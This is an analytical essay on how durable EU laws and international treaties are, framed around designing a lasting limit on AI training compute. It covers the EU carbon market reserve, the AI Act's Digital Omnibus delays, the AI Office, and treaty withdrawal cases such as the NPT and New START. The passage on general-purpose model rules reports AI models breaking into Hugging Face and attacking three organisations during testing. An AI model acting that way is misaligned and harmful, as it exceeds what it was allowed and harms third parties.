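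If a government still disobeys, the Commission can sue it, and the Court can impose fines. In October 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland's constitutional tribunal had ruled earlier that month that parts of EU law could not override the national constitution. The government refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. International courts rarely have such a way to collect fines, and it works best against countries that receive a lot of EU money. A separate EU law, adopted in December 2020, makes some funding conditional on the rule of law. The Court rejected challenges to that law from Poland and Hungary, according to PAP's *CJEU dismisses Polish complaint over rule of law conditionality* (2022).

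### Who can undo a rule

Poland has also tried to overturn a climate law in court. In 2016 it asked the Court to annul the Market Stability Reserve, a mechanism that raises the price of carbon permits, which is unwelcome in a country that burns so much coal. According to a case summary on InforMEA, a UN-backed environmental law portal, Poland argued that the Council should have used the procedure for measures that significantly affect a country's choice of energy sources, which requires unanimity and would have let Poland veto the reserve. The Court dismissed the suit in June 2018 (Carbon Pulse, *EU court dismisses Poland’s bid to scrap MSR*, 2018). Poland sued again in 2023 over a later law on the same reserve.

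A government that loses in court can leave the Union, as Britain did, but that means giving up the whole single market to escape one rule. If it stays, it needs allies to repeal the law. A repeal follows the same procedure as the original law, so it needs a proposal from the Commission, a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council. Any 13 governments can block it in the Council, and so can four that together represent more than 35 per cent of the Union's population.

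A limit on AI compute adopted this way would be fairly safe in its fifth year if only one government, even a large one, had changed its mind. It would be much less safe if most governments had, because a coalition big enough to pass a law can also weaken it. The coalition could do this without repealing the law, by moving a date, adding an exemption or adjusting a formula, and few voters would notice. The European Central Bank's independence is better protected because changing it requires the agreement of all 27 member states.

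### A formula for surplus carbon permits

Majorities have both strengthened and weakened the EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005. The EU caps the number of allowances, each of which permits the emission of one tonne of carbon dioxide, and lowers the cap every year. Power stations, factories and airlines buy allowances at auction, receive some free, and trade them. A company that hands in too few to cover its emissions pays €100, adjusted for inflation, for each missing tonne and still owes the allowances.

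After the financial crisis of 2008, factories produced less and needed fewer emission allowances, but the EU had fixed the supply years in advance. By 2013 companies held about two billion more than they needed.

| Date | Approximate price per tonne | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2008 | almost €30 | Before the worst of the financial crisis |
| April 2013 | under €3 | Large surplus; Parliament rejects a plan to delay auctions |
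| Mid-2017 | €5 | Reserve agreed but not yet running |
| End of 2018 | €25 | Legislators have strengthened the reserve, which starts in January |
| February 2023 | over €100 | Reserve running, tighter cap, high gas prices |

The obvious remedy was to auction fewer emissions allowances, but each intervention needed a new vote. Parliament rejected a plan to delay some auctions in April 2013, then accepted a similar plan three months later. This unpredictability made it hard for companies to plan investments such as cleaner steelworks.

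In 2015 the EU agreed to replace such votes with a formula, the Market Stability Reserve. Each year the Commission publishes T, the number of allowances in circulation. The formula, as legislators later amended it, then sets how many allowances go into the reserve instead of to auction over the following twelve months:

- If T is above 1,096 million, 24 per cent of T goes into the reserve.
- If T is between 833 million and 1,096 million, the amount is T minus 833 million.
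- If T is between 400 million and 833 million, nothing moves.
- If T is below 400 million, the reserve releases 100 million allowances.

The total number of emissions allowances in circulation for 2025 was 1,023,494,202 (Semenova, 2026, *190 million ETS allowances will be transferred to the market reserve*). The EU is withholding the excess over 833 million, about 190 million allowances, between September 2026 and August 2027, and no minister voted on it. A further rule cancels whatever the reserve holds above 400 million. By the end of 2024, that rule had removed 3.2 billion allowances (European Commission, 2026), roughly three years of emissions from the companies covered.

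The allowance price rose about fivefold between mid-2017 and the end of 2018, before the reserve had withdrawn any allowances. The most likely reason is that legislators had just doubled the planned withdrawal rate and added the invalidation rule, and traders expected them to keep both changes. British bond investors had reacted similarly when the Bank of England gained control of interest rates. The rise after 2020 is weaker evidence of the reserve's effect, because the EU also tightened its 2030 climate target and the gas shortage pushed power companies back towards coal.

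In 2026 the formula itself came under pressure. ESG Today's *EU Commission Launches First of Planned ETS Carbon Market Reforms* reports that industry had been complaining about carbon costs, and that in March the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised national leaders early changes while defending the system as a whole. In April the Commission proposed to stop invalidating allowances. It reasoned that a larger stock would help the reserve calm the market in a future shortage, according to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*.

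*Shooting blanks* (2026), by the environmental group Carbon Market Watch, objected that the proposal came only months before a scheduled review of the whole system. It also defended invalidation because it stops the old surplus from coming back. The second objection is more serious, because a future majority can sell any allowance that is still in the reserve. In 2022 the Commission proposed selling some to raise €20 billion for energy projects, though legislators ended up taking most of the money from other allowances. Once an allowance is cancelled, legislators can replace it only by openly creating a new one.

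The repeal had not taken effect when Semenova reported this year's withdrawal. In July the Commission also proposed broader changes from 2031, including a higher cap on emissions. Oeko-Institut's *Out of balance* (2026) expects a higher cap to raise auction revenue but warns that it could weaken the carbon price. The formula has prevented annual fights over how much to withhold from the market, but a majority can still change it.

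### The 2040 climate target

The EU's longest commitment is the European Climate Law of 2021, which requires the Union to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 and to cut them by 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. The law left the 2040 target to later negotiations. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a 90 per cent cut. The Council settled its position in November, and negotiators reached a deal on 9 December, according to Carbon Gap's *2040 target*. Parliament approved the deal by 413 votes to 226, as ESG Today's *EU Lawmakers Approve Target to Reduce Emissions 90% by 2040* reported, and the Council adopted it on 5 March 2026.

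The 2040 target remained a 90 per cent cut in emissions, but the final law made it easier to meet. The Commission had wanted to let the EU meet up to 3 percentage points of the target by paying for cuts in other countries. ESG Today's *EU States Approve Target to Reduce Emissions 90% by 2040* records that the final law allows 5. Agence Europe's *EU Council validates 2040 climate target* (2026) points out that the EU therefore has to cut its own emissions by only 85 per cent. Its net domestic emissions in 2040 can be 15 per cent of the 1990 level, half as much again as the 10 per cent that a 90 per cent domestic cut would allow.

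The Commission must also review the target every two years. According to the European Parliament's *EU climate law*, the Commission may then propose changing the target, for instance to protect competitiveness. The reviews will give opponents a regular chance to try again, although supporters could also use them to ask for more.

As part of the same deal, legislators delayed a second trading system from 2027 to 2028. It will put a carbon price on fuel for road vehicles and buildings, so households will notice it on their petrol and heating bills. The costs of the 2040 target fall mostly on future governments, whereas the costs of the trading system were about to fall on present ones. Present governments accepted the target and delayed the trading system, much as the theory of time inconsistency would predict.

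### What the Digital Omnibus changed

EU legislators agreed the AI Act in 2024 with a staggered timetable, which Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) reproduces. Two years later they amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, for example on some kinds of social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
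| Duties of companies that make general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

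A company that sells a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, will have to manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation and make sure that people can oversee it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause on these duties and on those for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that there would be no pause or grace period, but on 19 November the Commission proposed a delay.

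The law required the duties to begin on 2 August 2026 whether or not anyone was ready, so opponents needed a majority in both chambers before that date. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline and about eight months after the proposal.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the first proposal, which would have tied the new start date to the readiness of technical standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for high-risk uses. The final law sets fixed dates instead. These are easier for companies to plan around, but if the standards are late, legislators will again have to decide whether to postpone.

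The sixteen-month delay also means that systems released in the meantime can stay exempt after the duties take effect. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the start date is exempt until its maker significantly changes its design, and so are further copies of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A company that releases its hiring software in November 2027 could in principle sell it unchanged for years without meeting the new requirements.

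The Omnibus also made changes that had little to do with the timetable. Legislators moved machinery largely out of the Act and into its own safety law, and softened a duty on companies to train their staff in AI. But they also added the ban on sexual images and gave the Commission more power over AI systems whose makers also built the underlying model. The National Law Review (2026) warns companies against treating the package as a broad pause on AI regulation.

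### Rules for general-purpose models

The Omnibus left in place the rules on general-purpose models and the Commission's power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. These rules are the closest thing in EU law to a control on advanced AI. Providers of the most capable models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

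Christoph describes three powers that build on one another. The Commission can demand documents from a provider. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. Fines go up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. The Commission imposes these fines itself, whereas for data protection the EU relies on national regulators, some of which have been slow and short of staff.

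An early test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

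The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The outcome matters for any future limit because the EU's main threat, shutting a model out of its market, does little to stop a company from training a dangerous model elsewhere and keeping it for its own use.

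### Updating the rules without a new law

Legislators knew that AI would change faster than they could amend the Act, so they left some parts for the Commission to update. The best known is the threshold for models with "systemic risk", whose providers have stricter duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, though the provider can try to rebut the presumption. Training above the threshold is legal, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above a tenth of that amount.

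The Commission can change the number by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months of receiving it, or six if either asks for more time. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so a single government or small group can't stop an update as it could under a consensus rule. The Commission holds this power for five years at a time, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power.

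The Commission's power to update the Act's technical terms is probably the most useful part of the Act for anyone designing an AI limit, because those terms can change without changing the law's purpose. So far the Commission has not used it to change the threshold, which was still 10²⁵ operations in the European Commission's *Article 51* on 27 July 2026, two years after the Act took effect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026 and would no longer meet the threshold. The Commission can still place such a model in the systemic-risk class by a separate decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists.

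It is also unclear whether an update should raise or lower the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to keep it in line with the "state of the art" and mentions better algorithms and hardware as reasons to revise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But as companies build bigger models, more models will exceed the threshold, and the companies will argue that the law should cover only the most advanced ones. Delegation makes it quicker to move the threshold in either direction.

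The code of practice is even more flexible. It details how providers can meet their duties, and rewriting it does not require legislation. The Act's preamble set a target date of 2 May 2025, and the Commission published the code on 10 July. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Mistral signed it, while Meta refused. Christoph notes that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information. But the duties come from the Act, and the code has limited legal force. The Omnibus removed the Commission's option to approve it by a formal legal act. A company can therefore abandon the code when it becomes inconvenient and try to show compliance another way.

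### The AI Office inside the Commission

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, which it created by its own decision in January 2024. The Office is part of the Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology and has no separate legal existence. According to the annotated text of *Article 64* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every mention of the Office as a mention of the Commission.

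The AI Office employs more than 140 people, of whom just over 40 work in the AI safety unit, according to a reply to Parliament reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit at 36 people just before enforcement began. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a figure of 71 for the safety and compliance units together and reports that about 40 more contract posts are expected during 2027. The think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Omnibus provides for "adequate resources" for the Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount depends on the usual negotiations over the EU budget.

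The AI Office is less independent than a central bank. Its head lacks the protection of a fixed term, and the commissioners can reorganise it by internal decision. It promotes European AI as well as regulating it, so the same managers are responsible for the industry's growth and its safety. The commissioners serve for five years and must not take instructions from governments, which gives the Office some distance from national politics. But they negotiate with those governments, and with the United States, over trade, defence and money. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Delegation is supposed to remove the kind of temptation a commissioner would face when weighing a fine on OpenAI against a trade deal.

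The Commission also proposes legislation, so when it wanted to delay the high-risk duties, it could start the process itself. The European Central Bank, by contrast, cannot rewrite its own mandate.

An independent regulator would be hard to create. In 1958 the Court ruled in the *Meroni* case that EU institutions may not hand wide discretion to bodies that the treaties do not mention. It relaxed this rule in 2014 for a financial regulator with tightly defined powers, but an agency that decided how much AI risk Europe should accept would probably still exceed the limit. Sprinz and Tørstad noted that the EU has never created an autonomous climate regulator either, and this rule may be part of the reason. There is also a democratic case for the present arrangement, because Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, and choices about AI involve the sort of value judgements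 that Tucker would keep away from unelected experts.

### Two readings of the postponement

Critics can see the Omnibus as a sign of weakness. Companies asked for a pause, the Commission publicly refused, and four months later it proposed one. The exemption for existing systems and the change for machinery helped industry in ways that had little to do with an impossible deadline. The EU also postponed its law against imports linked to deforestation by a year in December 2024, weeks before the start date, and again in December 2025.

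The official explanation, given in the preamble to the Omnibus, is that the timetable had become unworkable for two reasons. European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 for writing the technical standards that tell a company what "accurate" or "robust" requires in practice. Many governments were also late in appointing the authorities that would supervise companies. If the duties had started anyway, companies would have had to guess what the law required, and in some countries they would have had no regulator to ask.

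The choice of what to delay supports this explanation. The executives had also asked for relief from the general-purpose rules but did not get it. Those rules had a code of practice and a single enforcer, whereas the high-risk rules lacked standards and supervisors. A purely political retreat would probably have included the rules that the largest companies disliked most. However, the preamble also cites late "common specifications", a substitute for standards that the Commission can write itself. The Commission was therefore responsible for part of the delay, and an enforcer that is allowed to fall behind on its own work can create grounds for postponing the rules.

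On balance, the missing standards explain the new dates fairly well, and lobbying better explains the exemptions that came with them.

The two readings lead to different expectations for 2027. If the EU was repairing a bad schedule, either the standards should be ready in time or the Commission should write common specifications by mid-year, and the high-risk duties should begin on 2 December. If it was giving in to pressure, companies will ask for another delay even if the standards are finished, and will probably get one. A second delay with the standards still missing would do little to show which reading is right, since both predict it.

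The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic offer an earlier test. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, against X in December 2023, within months of gaining the power, and fined the company €120 million two years later. A similar pace would bring formal proceedings this winter and a decision around the end of 2028. If the Commission is yielding to pressure, it is more likely to let the requests for information lapse, or to accept vague promises and end the investigations. It could also drop the cases because the research exemption does cover them. The test would then be whether it asks Parliament and the Council to close the gap.

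## End dates and withdrawal clauses in treaties

A government that regrets an EU law can escape it only by leaving the whole Union. Most treaties are much easier to leave. They usually contain a withdrawal clause, and many also end on a set date unless the parties renew them. States could refuse to sign an AI treaty they can never leave, and a promise with an end date is sometimes more believable, so omitting both terms may not make a limit on AI last longer.

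A state can sometimes leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), it may do so only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give twelve months' notice. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, recounts how the lawyers who drafted this rule disagreed about which treaties imply that right. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, wanted to treat disarmament treaties as permanent. States have also disagreed in practice. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and soon returned.

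Treaties with withdrawal clauses usually require six or twelve months' notice, and some also bar withdrawal for the first several years. Few require a departing state to give a reason. Arms control treaties often do, but they generally let the state judge for itself whether its reason is good enough.

### Why a shorter promise can be easier to believe

Long treaties can be hard to agree on and to keep because events may change who gains from them. A state may think an agreement is fair today but not know whether it will still be fair in ten years. If the agreement is permanent, the state may refuse to sign, or sign and then break it when the terms become unfavorable. Its partners can foresee this and will trust its promise less. If the agreement lasts five years, both the state and its partners can be fairly confident that it will want to comply for that long.

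The political scientist Barbara Koremenos built this argument into a general theory. In *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law* (Koremenos, 2016), she calls uncertainty a major source of broken agreements and expects states to break fewer agreements that allow for it. She predicts that states will choose end dates when uncertainty is high. To test this, she drew 234 agreements at random from the UN's treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of coders judged what problem each agreement addressed and a separate group recorded its terms, so that knowing the terms could not bias the first group's judgements. About 60 per cent of the agreements involved high uncertainty, and these were more likely to have an end date.

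End dates are common in treaties. Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* reports them in over 80 per cent of the economic agreements in its sample and just over half of the environmental ones. An earlier study of hers found them in two-thirds of 146 treaties. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) reports that 70 per cent of the 234 agreements have a withdrawal clause and 19 per cent have an escape clause, which lets a member temporarily suspend its obligations without leaving. Only 13 agreements, around 6 per cent, have no end date and neither kind of clause.

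Koremenos's favourite example is the coffee agreement of 1962. Exporting countries wanted quotas to keep the price up, and importers agreed to enforce them. Brazil and Colombia dominated the market and wanted to lock in their shares, while African producers were growing fast and refused to be held to their 1962 position. The two sides could not have agreed on a permanent division of the market, but they accepted a temporary one because the African states could expect a better share at the next negotiation. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, records that members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and that Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in the first agreement to 30.8 per cent in 1983. The United States, the largest importer, probably would not have joined a permanent cartel. It disliked cartels but feared that a collapse in coffee prices would push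 Latin America towards communism.

In 1989 members of the coffee agreement failed to agree on new quota shares and suspended the quotas, and the price fell by roughly half within months. Koremenos regards the end of the quotas as a success because they were no longer needed, but many growers saw it differently. The treaty depended on members wanting to renew it, and the United States had less reason to do so by 1989 because its fear of communism in Latin America had faded.

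A compute limit for AI models would become outdated at least as easily as a coffee quota. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, then after three years a fixed limit would permit models as capable as those that originally needed 27 times as much compute. After ten years the factor would be about 59,000, so nobody could sensibly promise to keep the same limit forever. There is much less reason to put an end date on the treaty's purpose, since a state that wants to avoid catastrophe when it signs will presumably still want to ten years later.

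### Exit as an insurance policy

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer compares a withdrawal clause to insurance. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, he argues that the right to leave brings in states that would otherwise stay out, and lets negotiators agree on deeper obligations than they could if states could not withdraw.

Suppose a state is considering a ten-year treaty. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it will gain 10 a year from the treaty and a 30 per cent chance that it will lose 30 a year. If the state cannot leave, the expected value of joining is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, and it stays out. If it can leave after two years, the most it can lose is 60, so the expected value becomes 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 60 = 52, and it joins. The other members could also make the treaty somewhat more demanding, and the state would still join.

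A withdrawal clause insures a state that may want to leave, but it can harm the other members. They may have closed factories or scrapped weapons expecting everyone to stay, and the easier it is to leave, the less they will want to invest in complying. A state can also threaten to leave to extract concessions. Helfer concludes that negotiators should make leaving hard enough to deter a state that merely finds the rules inconvenient, but not so hard that states cheat in secret or refuse to join.

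How long a state must wait to leave a treaty seems to depend on what negotiators fear. Koremenos and Allison Nau, whose 2010 study Helfer summarises, found longer notice periods in treaties where each member would gain by cheating while the others complied. Notice gives the others time to react. Notice periods were also longer where governments had trouble binding their future selves (the problem of time inconsistency). But more than half of the security agreements in their sample of 142 had no exit clause.

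States do use these clauses. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, although only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral agreements he examined, or 3.5 per cent, had lost a member this way. Some states left because they rejected the rules. Others left as a bargaining move, as the United States did with UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, before rejoining. Others left an old treaty because they had joined a newer one on the same subject, and these withdrawals don't suggest a lack of commitment.

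### The nuclear treaty that became permanent

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allows five states to have nuclear weapons and bars all other members from having them. The first American and Soviet drafts, in 1967, had no end date. Italy and West Germany, among others, were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons permanently without knowing whether their neighbours would join, whether their civil nuclear industries would suffer, or whether the nuclear powers would disarm. The final text therefore set an initial term of 25 years from 1970, after which a conference would decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

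By 1995 most of those doubts had eased and nearly every state had joined the NPT. Over a hundred countries backed an indefinite extension, while Indonesia and ten others preferred rolling terms of 25 years, which would have preserved some leverage over the nuclear powers. The conference adopted the indefinite extension without a vote, along with a set of promises that included completing a treaty to ban nuclear tests by 1996. Governments finished that treaty on time, but it has still not entered into force. The NPT's members without nuclear weapons had used its end date to obtain the promise of a test ban, and after the indefinite extension they could no longer use that date to press for the ban to take effect.

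This case best supports Koremenos's theory. States that would not commit to a permanent treaty in 1968 did so after seeing it work for 25 years. An AI agreement could also start with a fixed term and become permanent later, though 25 years is far too long for a first term in a field that changes so quickly.

The NPT is permanent, but its members can leave. A member must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and state the "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea joined in 1985 and gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors had found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, in return for talks with the United States. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that only one day remained. The Security Council took no action,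 and the other parties never formally settled whether North Korea had left. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The NPT's three-month notice period was meant to give the Security Council time to change the departing state's mind. North Korea's claim that it owed only one more day's notice was legally doubtful, but full notice would have made little difference unless the Council was willing to act. A more basic weakness is that a state can learn to handle nuclear material as a member in good standing, then withdraw and keep that knowledge. Under the Vienna Convention, it remains responsible for breaches committed before its withdrawal took effect, but that did little for South Korea's security. A state leaving an AI agreement would likewise keep its engineers and any chips the agreement had let it hold.

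### When the end date arrives

New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its term was ten years, and the parties could extend it by up to five. They did so in February 2021, two days before it was due to expire. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but promised to keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same.

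New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. When the six months were up, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, found no such discussion under way. Washington had passed over the Russian offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" and warned that they would take a long time, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026) in *Russian Nuclear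 Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but their agreement set no numerical limits on weapons.

An end date changes what happens if governments do nothing. A permanent treaty continues until a member goes to the trouble of leaving and takes the blame for it, while New START lapsed because nobody had arranged a replacement. The coffee exporters had a reason to return to negotiations every few years, but the United States and Russia were barely talking when their deadline came. It is hard to say how much harm the end date did, since inspections had already stopped and the United States had withdrawn from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date. But one side had publicly offered to keep to New START's limits, and the other could have agreed more easily if the treaty had still been in force.

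Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The limits would have ended in stages, on dates set by what diplomats call sunset terms.

| Limit on Iran | Length | Due to end |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,000 older centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years | about 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent, and a stockpile of 300 kg | 15 years | about 2031 |
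| Monitoring of centrifuge production | 20 years | about 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium mines and mills | 25 years | about 2041 |

Critics of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal said that Iran could wait for the deal's limits to expire. President Barack Obama conceded that year that by years 13 to 15 of the deal, Iran might need almost no time to produce enough material for a bomb. His administration replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would still bind Iran, and that no permanent limit had been on offer.

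A known end date can weaken an agreement before it expires. Members often comply because they expect others to retaliate if they don't, and near the end there is little time left to retaliate. Each side then has a motive to prepare early for the agreement's end. Under an AI limit, for example, a developer could buy chips and improve its methods so that it could start a huge training run the day after the limit expired.

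The Iran nuclear deal broke down before its end dates could do this damage. President Donald Trump gave the end dates as one of his reasons for leaving in May 2018. The deal was a political commitment without a withdrawal clause, so he could leave without notice or a vote. Iran began to exceed its limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, a decade before the 3.67 per cent limit was due to end.

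One deadline in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal pushed governments to act. Any participant could restore the UN's earlier sanctions without facing a veto, but only until 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany started the process in late August, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Russia, China and Iran dispute that this was lawful. The Europeans had put off the decision for years and might have waited longer if their power to restore the sanctions had been permanent.

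### Leaving the climate treaties

The UN climate convention of 1992 has almost the same withdrawal clause as the Paris Agreement, and so does the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emissions targets for industrialised countries. A country must wait three years before it can give a year's notice of withdrawal.

| Exit | Announced | Notice filed | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada from Kyoto | 12 December 2011 | 15 December 2011 | 15 December 2012 |
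| United States from Paris | 1 June 2017 | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| United States from Paris again | 20 January 2025 | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| United States from the climate convention | 7 January 2026 | 27 February 2026 | due 27 February 2027 |

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to bring its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but its emissions were far above that target. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost of complying at $13.6 billion and objected that the treaty did not cover the United States or China, according to Physics Today's *Canada to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol* (2011). Canada's withdrawal took effect sixteen days before the target period ended. In a later note, *Canada’s withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol and its effects on Canada’s reporting* (2014), the UNFCCC secretariat could not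 determine whether Canada still owed the reports that would have shown whether it complied.

Kent told Canada's parliament that the decision to withdraw "formalizes what we have said since 2006", namely that the government would not implement the Kyoto Protocol (IISD, 2011). The withdrawal clause was therefore not to blame for Canada's emissions, but it did spare the country a formal finding of breach. A longer notice period, or a rule that members must answer for a target period they have begun, would have prevented Canada from using withdrawal to avoid that finding.

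The waiting period delayed the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement more than the second. Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal seven months after the agreement took effect, but he had to wait more than two years to file notice because countries could not do so in the agreement's first three years. The withdrawal became final after the 2020 election, which he lost. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States returned on 19 February 2021 after 107 days outside. The three years had long passed when Trump announced the second withdrawal, so it took effect only about a year later. Waiting periods of this kind protect a treaty while it is new, and in a democracy it helps if they last longer than one term of office.

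In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave the climate convention itself, along with 65 other international bodies. At first it was unclear whether a formal exit would follow, because the presidential memorandum defined withdrawal from UN entities as ceasing to participate or pay, "to the extent permitted by law" (Carbon Brief, *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate*, 2026). The United States then filed notice on 27 February, according to the United Nations' official notification, *United States of America* (2026). It therefore remains a party until 27 February 2027 and could still revoke the notice. No other country has given notice to leave the convention, and Resources reported in early 2026 that none had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement.

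### Why returning can be harder than leaving

President Obama joined the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate, arguing that it added no binding obligations of the kind that need Senate approval. President Biden could therefore bring the United States back in with a signature and a thirty-day wait.

The US Senate approved the climate convention in 1992 by 92 votes to 0, well above the two-thirds that the constitution requires for a treaty. No climate treaty would get such a majority now. Several lawyers, including Oona Hathaway of Yale and Sue Biniaz, a former US climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief that the 1992 vote probably still counts, so a future president could rejoin without a new Senate vote and the US would be a member again after ninety days. Michael Gerrard of Columbia cautioned that no court has tested this theory. Joanna Depledge, who studies the negotiations at Cambridge,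 thinks a new vote is needed and sees "no way back".

This also affects the Paris Agreement, since only members of the convention may belong to it. In November 2026, Democratic members of Congress attended the UN climate conference in Türkiye and called for a return to the agreement. One of them, Yassamin Ansari, expected that American climate leadership would require a Democratic president in 2029, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). That president would first have to settle US membership in the convention.

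In practice, US presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own. The Constitution doesn't mention withdrawal, and the Supreme Court declined to rule on the question in 1979. A president might thus need 67 senators to join an AI treaty, while a successor could leave it by sending a letter. Congress can try to change this, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO on their own. Some other countries restrict withdrawal more tightly. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) cites a 2017 South African court ruling that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval. The government then revoked its notice of withdrawal.

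Senate approval may still be worth seeking for other reasons, such as the political support it demonstrates. But it does little to stop a later president from withdrawing, and it could keep the country out permanently after one does.

### How small risks add up

An AI agreement might depend on a few states that nobody can replace, such as the United States, China and a country that makes the most advanced chips. If there are three such states and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the probability that all three remain for ten years is 0.95³⁰ (three states times ten years), or about 21 per cent.

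| Yearly chance that each state leaves | All three remain after 5 years | All three remain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 21% |
| 1% | 86% | 74% |
| 0.35% | 95% | 90% |

The percentages in the first column are invented. Real risks would vary with elections and the technology, and they would not be independent across states. If all three states tended to want to leave in the same years, the agreement would be more likely to survive than the table suggests. In the top row, its chance of lasting ten years could be at most 60 per cent.

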